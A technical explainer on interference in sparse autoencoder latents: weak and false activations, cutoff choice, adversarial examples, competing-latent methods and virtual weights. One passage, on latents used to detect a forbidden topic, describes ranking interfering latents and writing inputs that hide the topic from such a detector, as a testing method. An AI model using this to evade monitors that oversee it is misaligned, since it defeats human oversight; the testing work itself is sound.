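"Christmas" lies on December's side of the circle. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, its reading is 0.2, although the correct value is 1. Words such as "December" and "day" raise the reading. In 81% of the held-out texts that contain "Christmas", the interference brings the reading closer to 1. A text that mentions all twelve months adds almost nothing to the reading, because contributions from opposite sides of the circle cancel. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, interference from words like "barometric"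 improves the reading in every held-out text that contains "mbar".

When a text mentions December but not Christmas, as many do, the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false reading for "Christmas", but they also make the reading poor when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context. The trade-off is sharper for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames. The autoencoder recovers over half of their variance in real texts but almost none when each word appears alone.

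The role of each mechanism varies by word. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovers at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words need the ReLU to reach that level. The remaining 5,400 or so do not reach it either way, presumably because the autoencoder stores them too poorly. These counts do not separate useful interference from noise, since a word can have both. "Beatles", for example, benefits from its context and also needs filtering.

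These results change what interference means when the feature is present. Part of a Christmas reading comes from December because December is evidence for Christmas. The results change less for off-target activations. In the linear case, the reading of an absent word is exactly $-\varepsilon_i$, so false readings come only from the variation that the shared patterns fail to capture. But that variation may still be related to the text. For example, a passage about December may produce a faint Christmas reading that matches the season even though the word "Christmas" is absent. An interpreter would find that such firings exceed the random-overlap estimate and share a theme.

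A shared theme doesn't show that the model represents the feature accurately, either. Even words for which the autoencoder recovered less than 30% of the variance were placed near related words, with separate groups for medicine, astronomy and chemistry. The autoencoder had arranged these words by which others they occur with before it had enough capacity to represent each one individually.

The overlap here comes from how the model itself arranges features, unlike the overlap that appears when a badly chosen L0 tilts a latent during SAE training. It is less certain whether language models rely on it as much as the autoencoder does, since the autoencoder only rebuilds lists of words and no later layer reads its output. The researchers also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, but they trained it to report which words had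 already appeared, not to predict the next one. They have no general rule for when a network will exploit interference or filter it out.

Weak activations can also be informative without any superposition, if the model stores a quantity. The same researchers trained a small network to predict in which of eight compass directions one US city lies from another. They could read latitude and longitude from its internal vectors for 1,000 cities, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 on held-out cities. The network's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when they kept just the vector directions that encode the coordinates and set everything else to its average. It fell to 22% when they removed just those directions. A latent along such a direction would fire weakly on cities in the middle of the range, and those weak activations would measure a quantity that the network uses.

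### Overlap weighted by use

In a trained SAE nobody knows the true features, so one can study only how its latents overlap and how often that overlap matters. Costa and Tolooshams combine the two in a measure they call effective interference:

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij} .$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the dot product of the decoder directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which both latents are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activation strengths on those tokens. Two latents that are never active on the same token have no effective interference, however much their directions overlap.

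Very different pairs can have the same value, as in these two invented ones:

| Pair | Overlap $\rho$ | Both active $\pi$ | Average product $M$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and weak | 0.2 | 1% of tokens | 1 | 0.002 |
| Rare and strong | 0.2 | 0.01% of tokens | 100 | 0.002 |

If each encoder row equals its decoder direction, a partner at strength 1 adds 0.2 to a latent's score, and a partner at strength 10 adds 2. With a threshold of 0.5, only the stronger partner can activate the latent by itself. The three factors are therefore more useful than their product for investigating weak activations.

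Interference also affects the encoder, which has to output the right strength for a latent even though other latents leak into its score. Costa and Tolooshams start from a heavily constrained SAE that has no bias and uses the same unit-length vectors for its encoder rows and decoder directions. This SAE cannot offset the leakage, so training pushes latents that fire together towards right angles, though latents that rarely fire together can still overlap.

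A bias relaxes this pressure, because it can subtract the average leakage that a latent receives while active:

$$b_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} \rho_{ij}\, \mathbb{E}[z_j \mid z_i > 0] .$$

A bias can't follow the leakage from token to token. If a latent receives no leakage on half of its tokens and 0.8 on the other half, a bias of −0.4 leaves its strength wrong by 0.4 on every token. Another option is to adjust the length of each encoder row, which scales the whole score. For a latent with an average strength of 2 and an average leakage of 0.4, the right factor is $2/2.4$, or 0.83.

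The last option is to give the encoder its own directions, as most SAEs do, so that each row can point away from the latents that often activate with its own. The ideal row depends on which other latents are active, but each latent has only one row, so that row has to be a compromise across all the combinations that occur.

Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs of four designs on Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 40. During training, the overlap between directions grew while the effective interference fell from an early peak, so training reduced overlap specifically among latents that fire together. The learned biases were close to the values the formula predicts, with an average gap of 0.04 to 0.05 for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and 0.11 to 0.14 for Matryoshka SAEs (which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) and JumpReLU SAEs.

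Interference was large in SAEs with separate encoder directions. The squared length of the reconstruction is the sum of what each latent contributes alone plus a term for each overlapping pair. The absolute values of the pair terms added up to roughly 40–50% of the squared length, and the positive terms exceeded the negative ones by about 15–25% of it. In the constrained design, the positive and negative terms largely cancelled. Publicly released SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B mostly had more interference than the ones trained for this comparison.

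However, these percentages provide little evidence about weak activations. Each pair's term is a product of two strengths, so strong activations could account for nearly all of the 40–50% even if every weak one were noise.

A positive $I_{ij}$ also doesn't mean that the overlap is beneficial, as Costa and Tolooshams stress, although they call such interference constructive. The sign depends only on whether the two contributions lengthen or shorten the reconstruction. On the Hebrew token from earlier, the Hebrew latent is correctly at 10 and the Arabic latent wrongly at 2, with an overlap of 0.2. Their interaction is $0.2 \times 10 \times 2 = 4$, which counts as constructive even though the Arabic activation is pure error.

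Another limitation of the encoder analysis is that it takes the set of active latents as given and works out how the SAE adjusts their strengths, so it treats a latent that activated by mistake like any other. It can explain why a latent's activation is 2 instead of 2.4, but not why an Arabic latent is active on a Hebrew token at all. Splitting the latent's score into leaks from other latents is still the better way to explain that.

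### Does the model respond to small changes?

The second claim, that the model doesn't use weak activations, has some theoretical support. If every layer passed on all the interference it received and added its own, the errors would grow from layer to layer. A network that computes with many features in superposition should therefore have some way to suppress small errors, such as neurons that respond only above a threshold.

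If the network suppresses small errors, small changes to an activation vector should hardly affect the network's output. Stefan tested this on the small version of GPT-2 in *[Interim research report] Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). The experiments used ten-token passages of web text and changed the last token's vector just before the second of the model's 12 layers. They measured the effect on the output with the KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart.

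Turning real activation vectors in a random direction barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. With artificial vectors that had the same average and the same correlations between entries, the output began to change immediately. Stefan calls the flat region around a real vector an activation plateau. The proposed explanation is that a random change spreads over some 20,000 features and affects each one too little to cross its threshold.

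The plateau is wide compared with a typical weak activation. Turning a vector by 40 degrees without changing its length moves it by about two thirds of that length. In the earlier example with 50 features at strength 1, the vector has a length of about 7, so a change of 0.5 turns it by no more than about 4 degrees. However, the plateau applies to changes in random directions, whereas a latent's direction is not random.

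Stefan also tried moving one real activation vector towards another, which should concentrate the change in fewer features. The output changed sooner than for random directions, as the theory predicts. But in September 2024, Stefan added a note expressing less confidence in this result, because further work had found effects of the random baseline that may largely explain the difference. Two later posts, *Activation Plateaus* (2025) and *Finding features in Transformers* (2026), returned to the subject.

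The plateaus may not need superposition either. A commenter on the post, Lawrence, pointed out that a model that works well on real text must give similar outputs for similar inputs, so its output should be stable around real activation vectors however it stores features. Stefan agreed that the experiments can't show whether superposition is responsible, but replied that Lawrence's argument doesn't explain how the network stays stable. When the activations were changed at the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between real and random vectors disappeared. The layers between the second and the twelfth therefore seem to absorb the change.

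This modestly supports the view that weak activations are noise. It suggests that later layers in one small, old model can tolerate a small error spread over many features, but it does not show that they ignore a weak activation of any particular latent.

### Removing only the weak part

A more direct test is to remove a latent's weak activations and leave its strong ones alone. On every token where the latent is active but below a chosen threshold, the experimenter subtracts its contribution $z_i d_i$ from the activation vector, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much worse its next-token predictions become. The subtraction should use the real activation vector, not the SAE's reconstruction, because the SAE's errors could hide the effect.

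The result needs a comparison, since any change to the vector might have some effect. One option is to subtract the same amount along random directions. Stefan found that the model is much less sensitive to uniformly random directions than to random directions that follow the correlations in real activity, so the correlated directions are a fairer baseline. Another option is to lower the latent's strong activations by the same amount, for example from 6 to 5.5. If that affects the model but a drop from 0.5 to zero does not, the model has some way of filtering out weak activations.

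Even a clear effect on the model's predictions may not come from removing the weak activation. On the Hebrew token, subtracting 2 units of the Arabic direction brings the Arabic reading down to zero, but it also lowers the Hebrew reading from 10 to 9.6, because the directions overlap. If the predictions get worse, the weaker Hebrew signal may be the cause. One way to tell is to compare how much the probabilities of Arabic and Hebrew tokens change. If the model used the weak Arabic activation, the Arabic probabilities should change more.

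Testing latents one at a time may miss effects that add up. If 20 latents with orthogonal directions are each active at 0.5, their combined contribution has a length of 2.2. That is about 32% of the length of a vector of length 7, compared with 7% for a single latent. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test with the weak activations of many latents removed together, and to compare the result with the sum of the separate effects.

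### Inputs that make interference add up

A test on ordinary text covers only the combinations of features that ordinary text contains. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets them wrong, can contain others. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition increased.

If 16,384 features point in random directions in 768 dimensions, about 46 of them overlap with any given feature by more than 0.1. Five of those 46, each present at strength 1, add more than 0.5 to that feature's reading even when it is absent. If 50 features are active at a time, independently of each other, fewer than one token in a million would contain five of the 46 by chance. An attacker who knows the directions can include all five deliberately. If the features were at right angles, no combination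 of other features could add to the reading.

Some evidence from 2025 links interference between features to adversarial examples. As Elimadi reports, Gorton and Lewis argued in *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are superposition* (2025) that adversarial examples exploit overlapping features. They also found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as clean ones, reduces superposition. Costa and Tolooshams cite further work showing that interference patterns carry over from one model to another, so an attacker need not start from scratch for each model.

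Elimadi reproduced the reduction in toy networks with 100 features and examined which features disappear. In one experiment, 30 features were strong when present, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. This suggests that a network may withstand attacks better without its weak features.

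However, the settings made that outcome likely. The attacks could be as large as a tenth of the average input's length, or about 1, which is five times the strength of a weak feature. Losing a weak feature also adds 900 times less squared error than losing a strong one. Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the ones kept, but that finding needs checking because the printed formula compares the network's 20 dimensions with one another, not its 100 features.

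Tests on image classifiers contradict the simple version of the theory, in which superposition is what makes networks vulnerable and adversarial training should therefore always reduce it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested this in networks ranging from a single layer to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. It estimated the number of features from how evenly an SAE's total activation is spread over its latents. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number in tasks with two classes, but cut it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. The effect also depended on capacity. Single-layer networks with 8 units always lost features, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes.

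A network can therefore become more robust while storing more features. Interference could still be the weak point, because the total number of features does not show which ones overlap or in which direction. In Elimadi's networks, the surviving features tended to form opposite pairs, whose interference is negative and is removed by the ReLU. But the estimated number of features also depends on the SAE's settings, and none of these experiments involved the latents of a language model.

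The risk to an interpreter is greatest when someone has a reason to manipulate the latent's activation, for example when the latent is used to detect a forbidden topic. Ordinary text will not show how the latent behaves under such manipulation. A better test is to rank the other latents by how much they contribute to the detector's score through interference, $w_i \cdot d_j$, and write passages that combine the topics of the highest-ranked latents. To look for inputs that hide the forbidden topic from the detector, a tester can do the same with the latents whose values are most negative.

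## Choosing a cutoff and paying for it

Using a latent as a yes-or-no detector requires choosing a cutoff for its score. Raising the cutoff removes false firings but also some true ones. The earlier example shows how steep this trade-off is. It has 768 dimensions, 16,384 latents and 50 active features at strength 1, and each latent's score is the plain dot product of the activation vector with its feature's direction. Interference spreads the scores of absent features around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.255, and those of present features around 1 by about the same amount.

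| Cutoff | False firings per token | Missed features (of 50) | Share of firings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 410 | 1 | 11% |
| 0.75 | 27 | 8 | 61% |
| 0.88 | 5 | 16 | 88% |
| 1.0 | under 1 | 25 | 97% |

Total errors are lowest at a cutoff near 0.88, but there are still about 20 per token when only 50 features are present. No cutoff on this score works well, and turning the encoder rows would not help much because all the features are equally common.

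If a false firing and a miss are equally bad, the best cutoff for a feature of strength 1 is

$$t = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sigma^2 \ln\frac{1-p}{p},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the interference and $p$ is the share of tokens on which the feature is present. For a feature present half the time, the cutoff is midway between 0 and 1. In the example $p$ is about 0.3%, so absent features have far more chances to cause an error, and the best cutoff rises to 0.88.

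### How each design sets its cutoff

The encoder of a ReLU SAE has to detect whether a feature is present and measure how strong it is, and it uses a single bias for both, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. An earlier version of their paper, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), works through a small case in which the two tasks conflict. If $s$ is the dot product, $t$ the threshold and $m$ a scale, the latent outputs $m(s - t)$ whenever $s$ exceeds $t$, so it measures strength from $t$. With $m = 1$ and $t = 0$, the strengths are right, but the latent fires on half of the inputs that lack the feature. Raising $t$ to $0.5$ makes false firing much less frequent, but a dot product of 1 then gives an output of 0.5. As in the pentagon, a larger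 scale can correct only one strength exactly.

The L1 penalty distorts strengths further, an effect known as shrinkage. For a latent whose direction is at right angles to the others, on a token where its feature has strength $f$, training minimises $(f - z)^2 + \lambda z$, where $z$ is the latent's activation. The minimum is at $z = f - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $f$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature at strength 1 comes out at 0.8, and a feature at 0.15 disappears. An L1 SAE therefore loses the faintest true activations and understates the rest. The penalty does little to remove faint false activations, because one at 0.05 adds only 0.02 to it.

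*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured shrinkage by fixing a trained decoder and searching for the activation strengths that best reconstruct each input. The search raised the strengths on average for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test while also keeping the same latents active, and got the same result. Multiplying the strengths by a constant only partly corrects the problem, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the L1 penalty also leaves the SAE with worse encoder and decoder directions.

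Their own solution, the Gated SAE, computes two scores for each latent. One decides whether the latent fires and the other sets its strength, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. Gated SAEs' reconstructions were about the right length, while those of ordinary SAEs were too short, especially under a strong penalty. Gated SAEs also needed only about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. They probably still lose very weak true activations, because the penalty pushes down the score that decides whether a latent fires, but activations that pass keep their full strength. In a blind comparison of 342 latents, raters found Gated and ordinary latents about equally interpretable, but they focused particularly on each latent's strongest examples, so the result is little evidence about weak ones.

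If both scores use the same encoder direction, a Gated SAE is equivalent to a simpler design called JumpReLU. A JumpReLU latent outputs its full score when that score is above a learned threshold and zero otherwise. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) trains these thresholds directly and penalises the number of active latents instead of their total strength, so a faint false firing is penalised as much as a strong one. For a latent at right angles to the others, firing at strength $f$ removes $f^2$ of squared error and adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$, so it lowers the loss only if $f$ is above $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, true activations below 0.5 disappear, and those above it keep their full strength.

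False firings that pass the threshold in a JumpReLU SAE also keep their full strength. With a threshold of 0.5 in the 768-dimensional example, the same latents fire in a ReLU SAE and a JumpReLU SAE, but the false firings average 0.10 in the ReLU SAE and 0.60 in the JumpReLU SAE. Correct firings make up 39% of the total activation strength in the ReLU SAE and 17% in the JumpReLU SAE. A rule such as "ignore anything below 0.2" therefore doesn't carry over from one design to the other.

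### Ranking instead of a fixed level

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token, whatever they are, instead of applying a fixed cutoff. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a looser version that ranks the scores of a whole batch of tokens together, so a complex token can have more active latents than a simple one. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference as one between a separate sparsity constraint for each token and a constraint shared across the batch.

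The two designs make their mistakes in different places. Suppose half of the tokens are quiet, with 25 features present, and half are busy, with 100, and the SAE may keep an average of 50 latents per token. If the scores are again plain dot products in 768 dimensions, each token gets the following firings:

| Design | Token | True firings | False firings | Missed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Quiet | 25 | 25 | 0 |
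| TopK | Busy | 36 | 14 | 64 |
| BatchTopK | Quiet | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| BatchTopK | Busy | 48 | 40 | 52 |

The total number of errors is almost the same. TopK has to select 50 latents even on a quiet token, so it fills half the places with the latents that interference has pushed highest. BatchTopK applies one threshold to all tokens, here just above 1. Interference never reaches that threshold on a quiet token, but it pushes 40 absent features above it on a busy one. An interpreter should therefore look for off-target activations on simple text in a TopK SAE and on complex text in a BatchTopK SAE. These figures come from untrained directions, so they show only the tendency. In the BatchTopK paper, trained BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activity better than TopK SAEs at the same average sparsity, but the paper did not test interpretability directly.

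If a BatchTopK SAE still ranked scores across a batch after training, a token's active latents would depend on which other texts were in the batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that BatchTopK SAEs therefore switch to a single global threshold in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, estimates that threshold from the scores selected during training. This makes a BatchTopK SAE a JumpReLU SAE whose latents all share one threshold. Because the latents still differ in their biases and in the lengths of their encoder rows, that threshold can be harder for some latents to reach than for others.

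### Comparisons on data with known features

Researchers can count both kinds of error on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on SynthSAEBench, with L0 values from 15 to 45 and five random seeds at each value. They counted any output above zero as a detection, which tests each SAE at its built-in cutoff.

Raising L0 increased sensitivity and lowered specificity, as expected from the cutoff table. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25, although JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and BatchTopK ranks scores. The number of latents an SAE activates seems to matter more than how it selects them. The best detector, a Matryoshka SAE, also uses BatchTopK, so its advantage over plain BatchTopK must come from the directions it learned.

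When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made firing strengths more variable, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty unexpectedly recovered the true feature directions better than any other design. They still became worse detectors, as did all the other designs. An SAE can have good directions but poor cutoffs, and a user can then improve its latents by choosing new cutoffs, without retraining.

### Letting latents compete

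Unlike a one-pass encoder, a method that lets latents compete can explain away interference, because it reduces a latent's activation when another latent already accounts for the same evidence.

In this example, the directions of two features, A and B, have a dot product of 0.6, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The table shows A's reading, then two ways to correct it for B.

| Present | A's reading | Minus 0.6 × B's reading | Minus 0.6 × B's true strength |
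|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| B only | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1.6 | 0.64 | 1 |

A's uncorrected reading is 0.6 when only B is present and 1 when only A is, and the gap between them leaves little room for interference from anything else. A one-pass encoder can make the first correction, because B's reading is a weighted sum of the activation vector. But A contributes to B's reading, so the correction also removes 36% of A's signal. The second correction removes none of A's signal, but it requires knowing whether B is present.

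Competition determines this by updating the two values in turn. On a token where only A is present, the original readings are 1 for A and 0.6 for B. Each round first subtracts 0.6 times B's current value from A's original reading, then subtracts 0.6 times A's new value from B's original reading. The values for A and B are 0.64 and 0.22 after one round, 0.87 and 0.08 after two, and 0.95 and 0.03 after three. With more rounds, B's false reading approaches 0 and A's value returns to 1.

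The one-pass correction is tolerable with only two features, but no encoder row can correct for all the others when there are thousands. Competition only has to subtract the features active on the token, which number 50 in the example instead of 16,384.

Vafaii and colleagues built a method of this kind, BeFOND, which has no encoder. It gives every latent a probability of being active and updates these probabilities repeatedly. A latent's probability rises if the activation vector points along its direction, and falls if other latents that are probably active overlap positively with it.

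To test whether the competition itself helps, they removed these interactions between latents in experiments on synthetic data. BeFOND then recovered the true directions less well, and the decline was larger when features overlapped more. Restoring only the interactions that lower probabilities reversed most of the decline. Restoring only the interactions that raise probabilities made almost the entire dictionary active.

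They also trained BeFOND on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens. The first measure in the table is the average accuracy, over 113 tasks, of a classifier that uses a single latent. The second measures how well one attribute that the model represents can be changed without affecting others. Each dictionary has about 524,000 latents.

| Method | Accuracy with one latent | Selective change |
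|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best one-pass SAE on the same budget | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Released JumpReLU SAE (8 billion tokens) | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Another iterative method | 0.751 | 0.685 |

Accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points, and the differences were smaller when the classifiers could use five latents. The gain in selective change is larger, but neither test measures how often latents activate weakly on unrelated text. The other iterative method also refines its answer for each token, yet it did worse than the one-pass SAEs, so repeated inference can't explain the whole improvement. Vafaii and colleagues also changed how the dictionary learns, so that it doesn't learn rare features more slowly than common ones.

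A Matching Pursuit SAE uses a different kind of competition. It picks the latent that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. On SynthSAEBench, it reconstructed the data better than any other design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, but its latents were poor detectors. When they increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its latents matched the true features less well. They attribute this to the SAE using accidental overlaps to fit the activation vector without finding the features that produced it. A latent can therefore help to reconstruct a token and still be a false detection.

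Competition also takes more computing time. BeFOND needed ten steps per token in the Gemma tests, and training its dictionary takes extra work. The difference is greater for a monitor that tracks a single topic, because a fixed-threshold SAE can compute one latent from one dot product, while competition needs the state of every latent that might overlap with it.

### Counting any firing as a detection

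Even a very low rate of false firings per token becomes a problem when a detector classifies whole texts. Suppose a latent fires on 0.1% of unrelated tokens, independently for each token. If one firing is enough to flag a text, the latent flags 10% of unrelated 100-token texts and 39% of unrelated 500-token texts. In practice, false firings tend to cluster in certain texts, which lowers these figures, but longer texts still contain more false firings.

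*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses this kind of rule to analyse material such as open-ended survey answers. The framework runs each answer through a language model with an SAE and records a 1 for every latent that fires on at least one token and a 0 for the rest. It then tests thousands of latents at once for differences between groups, such as people who did and did not receive some information. Another language model then describes the latents that differ.

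Carlson discards activation strength by default because researchers do not yet understand well what it measures. That concern is reasonable, and a yes-or-no entry is simple to interpret as whether the concept appeared in the text. But the rule still relies on strength, because it places the cutoff at the SAE's own threshold, where firings are least reliable. A firing at 0.05 counts as much as one at 6. The describing model, however, reads texts in which the latent is highly active, so its description may fit few of the faint firings that the table counts. Carlson does test each description on further texts from the same data, which can expose a poor match.

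If a latent fires falsely at the same rate in both groups, the measured difference between them is smaller than the real one. Suppose a concept appears in 50% of one group's answers and 30% of the other's, and the latent also flags 39% of the answers that lack the concept. The recorded shares are then about 70% and 57%, so a difference of 20 points shrinks to about 12.

Unequal text lengths are worse because they can create a difference where there is none. At the same false firing rate, a latent flags 18% of unrelated 200-token answers and 33% of unrelated 400-token answers. If an experiment only led one group to write more, many unrelated concepts would appear to have become more common in that group's answers. Carlson's statistical procedure limits how many chance differences pass as discoveries, but this difference is not due to chance, and a larger sample would make it look more certain.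 Analysts can guard against it by comparing texts of similar length or cutting them all to the same length.

A higher cutoff also helps, and the tokens it misses matter less when whole texts are judged. Reducing the false firing rate from 0.1% to 0.001% of tokens cuts the share of falsely flagged 500-token texts from 39% to 0.5%. If the interference is roughly normal, this requires a cutoff only about 40% further from the average score on unrelated text. More individual tokens will be missed, but a text that discusses the concept at length needs only one strong firing to be flagged.

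### When the list of active latents changes

Some researchers describe a text by the set of latents active on it and compare texts by how much their sets overlap. For this to work, adding detail to a text should add latents to its set without removing those that still apply, so the set for "a yellow shovel" should keep the latents that apply to any shovel.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this on several language models with up to 27 billion parameters, using 200 nouns, each in a short sentence of the form "This is a shovel." They added up to five adjectives before the noun and recorded which latents were active on the noun each time. Adding adjectives typically deactivated between 20% and 60% of the latents that were active on the bare noun. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and losses tended to be greater in later layers.

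In a TopK SAE, some latents inevitably drop out, because each newly active latent has to displace one that was already active. But latents also dropped out in SAEs without a fixed number of active latents. On synthetic data with nearly orthogonal features, however, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the right latents active.

Interference is an obvious possible cause, since the new features could push some latents below their thresholds. In the 768-dimensional example, ten additional features of strength 1 would shift every other reading by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.11. With a cutoff of 0.5, a latent at 0.55 would turn off about a third of the time, while one at 1 almost never would. Weak false activations should be especially unstable, because each depends on many small contributions that happen to add up. If interference is the cause, the lost latents should mainly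 be those that were barely active on the bare noun.

Bolik and colleagues looked instead at the scores after the loss. In their main example, a small Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer scored close to zero on the noun rather than strongly negative, so the adjective had usually not pushed them far down. However, "close to zero" means anywhere from the threshold to the same distance below zero, which includes both latents that just missed the threshold and latents with no signal at all. In a ReLU SAE trained on Mistral-7B, almost all such latents had clearly negative scores. That may only reflect the SAE's design, because a ReLU latent with a negative bias has a negative score whenever its feature is absent.

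They also simulated interference by adding random combinations of up to 2,000 decoder directions to the model's activation vector on the bare noun. They scaled each combination to the same length as that vector, then counted how many of the original latents turned off. In the Gemma models, adding directions with positive weights turned off about as many latents as real adjectives did in some early and middle layers, while mixed or negative weights turned off few. But the simulated losses did not grow with depth as the real ones did. In the other models, all three kinds of addition caused heavy losses, although real adjectives had similar effects in every model.

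Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference plausibly contributes to the losses but is unlikely to explain them alone. The simulation supports the first claim better than the second. It adds a vector as long as the original, made of hundreds of random directions, which is a much cruder change than adding one adjective. A mismatch between the two therefore doesn't show how much interference a real adjective causes. The model may also represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel, in which case some of the losses accurately reflect that difference.

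Feature absorption could have a similar effect if a more specific latent replaced a general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt it is the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern as the others.

The simplest precaution when comparing sets of latents is to use two cutoffs. A latent joins the set when its score exceeds the higher cutoff and leaves only when its score drops below the lower one. Small shifts around a single level then don't change the set. If the set still loses latents, the cause is not latents hovering around their thresholds.

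### Setting a cutoff in practice

A user can always raise a latent's cutoff by ignoring outputs below some level. Lowering the cutoff requires the latent's scores from before the SAE applies its threshold, because the SAE outputs zero for any score below it. It is therefore best to record these scores from the start.

Each latent needs its own cutoff because the best cutoff depends on how rare the feature is and on the spread, which varies from latent to latent. With a spread of 0.255 and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the best cutoff is 0.64 for a feature present on one token in ten and 1.10 for one present on one token in 10,000. The second cutoff is above the feature's average reading, so it misses about 65% of occurrences. For a feature that rare, a yes-or-no answer about a single token from this score is close to useless, and combining evidence from several tokens works better.

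The two errors are rarely equally bad. If a miss is $c$ times as bad as a false firing, the best cutoff falls by $\sigma^2 \ln c$. With the same spread, a monitor for which a miss is 100 times as bad should have its cutoff lowered by 0.30. This will produce many more false firings, and someone has to be available to check them.

These formulas assume normally distributed interference and a feature with one fixed strength, so they are only a starting point. It is better to score labelled text, choose a cutoff by trying every one on half of the text, and measure its errors on the other half. Choosing a cutoff and reporting its errors on the same examples makes it look better than it is.

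The labelled text should also have the real base rate, but a natural sample contains few cases of a rare property. A tester can instead measure the sensitivity $s$ on text that has the property and the false firing rate $q$ on text that lacks it, then combine them:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,q}.$$

If a detector fires on 90% of Arabic tokens and 0.1% of other tokens, then on a test set that is half Arabic, 99.9% of the tokens it fires on are Arabic. That share falls to 54% in the training data of Bricken and colleagues, where only 0.13% of tokens are Arabic.

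A useful report on a detector gives the cutoff, the share of occurrences it misses, the share of unrelated tokens on which it fires, and the base rate at which the user will run it. A reader can use these to work out the specificity at any other base rate. An F1 score alone is not enough, because it depends on the base rate and doesn't show which of the two errors is larger.

Someone with enough labels to do all this well may not need the latent. Linear classifiers trained on the activation vectors outperformed SAE latents on SynthSAEBench, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that earlier work found the same in real language models. Carlson observes that most critics of SAEs still grant them an advantage in discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A latent can therefore be a good way to find a property, even if a classifier is better at detecting it afterwards.

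## Reading connections between features through interference

A good cutoff helps an interpreter decide whether a feature is present on a token. To explain what the model does with that feature, the interpreter also needs to know which other features and output tokens it strengthens or weakens. Even someone who knew the exact direction of every feature would still face interference here. They would find strong connections between unrelated features, because all the connections run through the same crowded dimensions.

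The layers of a language model communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Suppose a source feature writes to the stream along direction $d_s$ and a target feature reads from it along direction $w_t$. One unit of the source then adds

$$U_{st} = w_t \cdot d_s$$

to the target's score. $U_{st}$ is a *virtual weight*. The model does not store it as a separate number, but anyone can calculate it by multiplying out the matrices between the two features. Some virtual weights are connections that improve the model's predictions. An *interference weight* exists only because directions overlap, and it either has no effect or makes the predictions worse.

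Genuine connections are hard to pick out among the accidental ones. In the earlier example with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, each source has an accidental weight above 0.1 to about 46 targets, so a genuine connection with a weight of 0.1 would rank about 47th by weight.

### How one connection leaks into others

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) described this problem under the name weight superposition. The note starts from the ideal weights $A_{ij}$ that would connect source $i$ to target $j$ if every feature had its own dimension. Squeezing both layers into fewer dimensions turns the weight between source $k$ and target $l$ into

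$$U_{kl} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(d_i \cdot d_k)(w_j \cdot w_l).$$

Suppose an Arabic feature has an ideal weight of 5 to the token for an Arabic letter. If the Hebrew feature's direction overlaps the Arabic one by 0.2, the Hebrew feature gets a weight of $5 \times 0.2 = 1$ to the same letter. If a Korean token's direction overlaps the Arabic letter's by 0.3, the Hebrew feature gets a weight of $1 \times 0.3 = 0.3$ to the Korean token. The Hebrew feature's ideal weight to both tokens is zero.

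*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) later questioned whether weights always add up in this way. Suppose a network has to double each of two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. The formula adds two contributions of 2 and gives a weight of 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both features. The formula still explains how leaks can arise, but it isn't a reliable way to work back to the ideal weights.

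### The first signs in a language model

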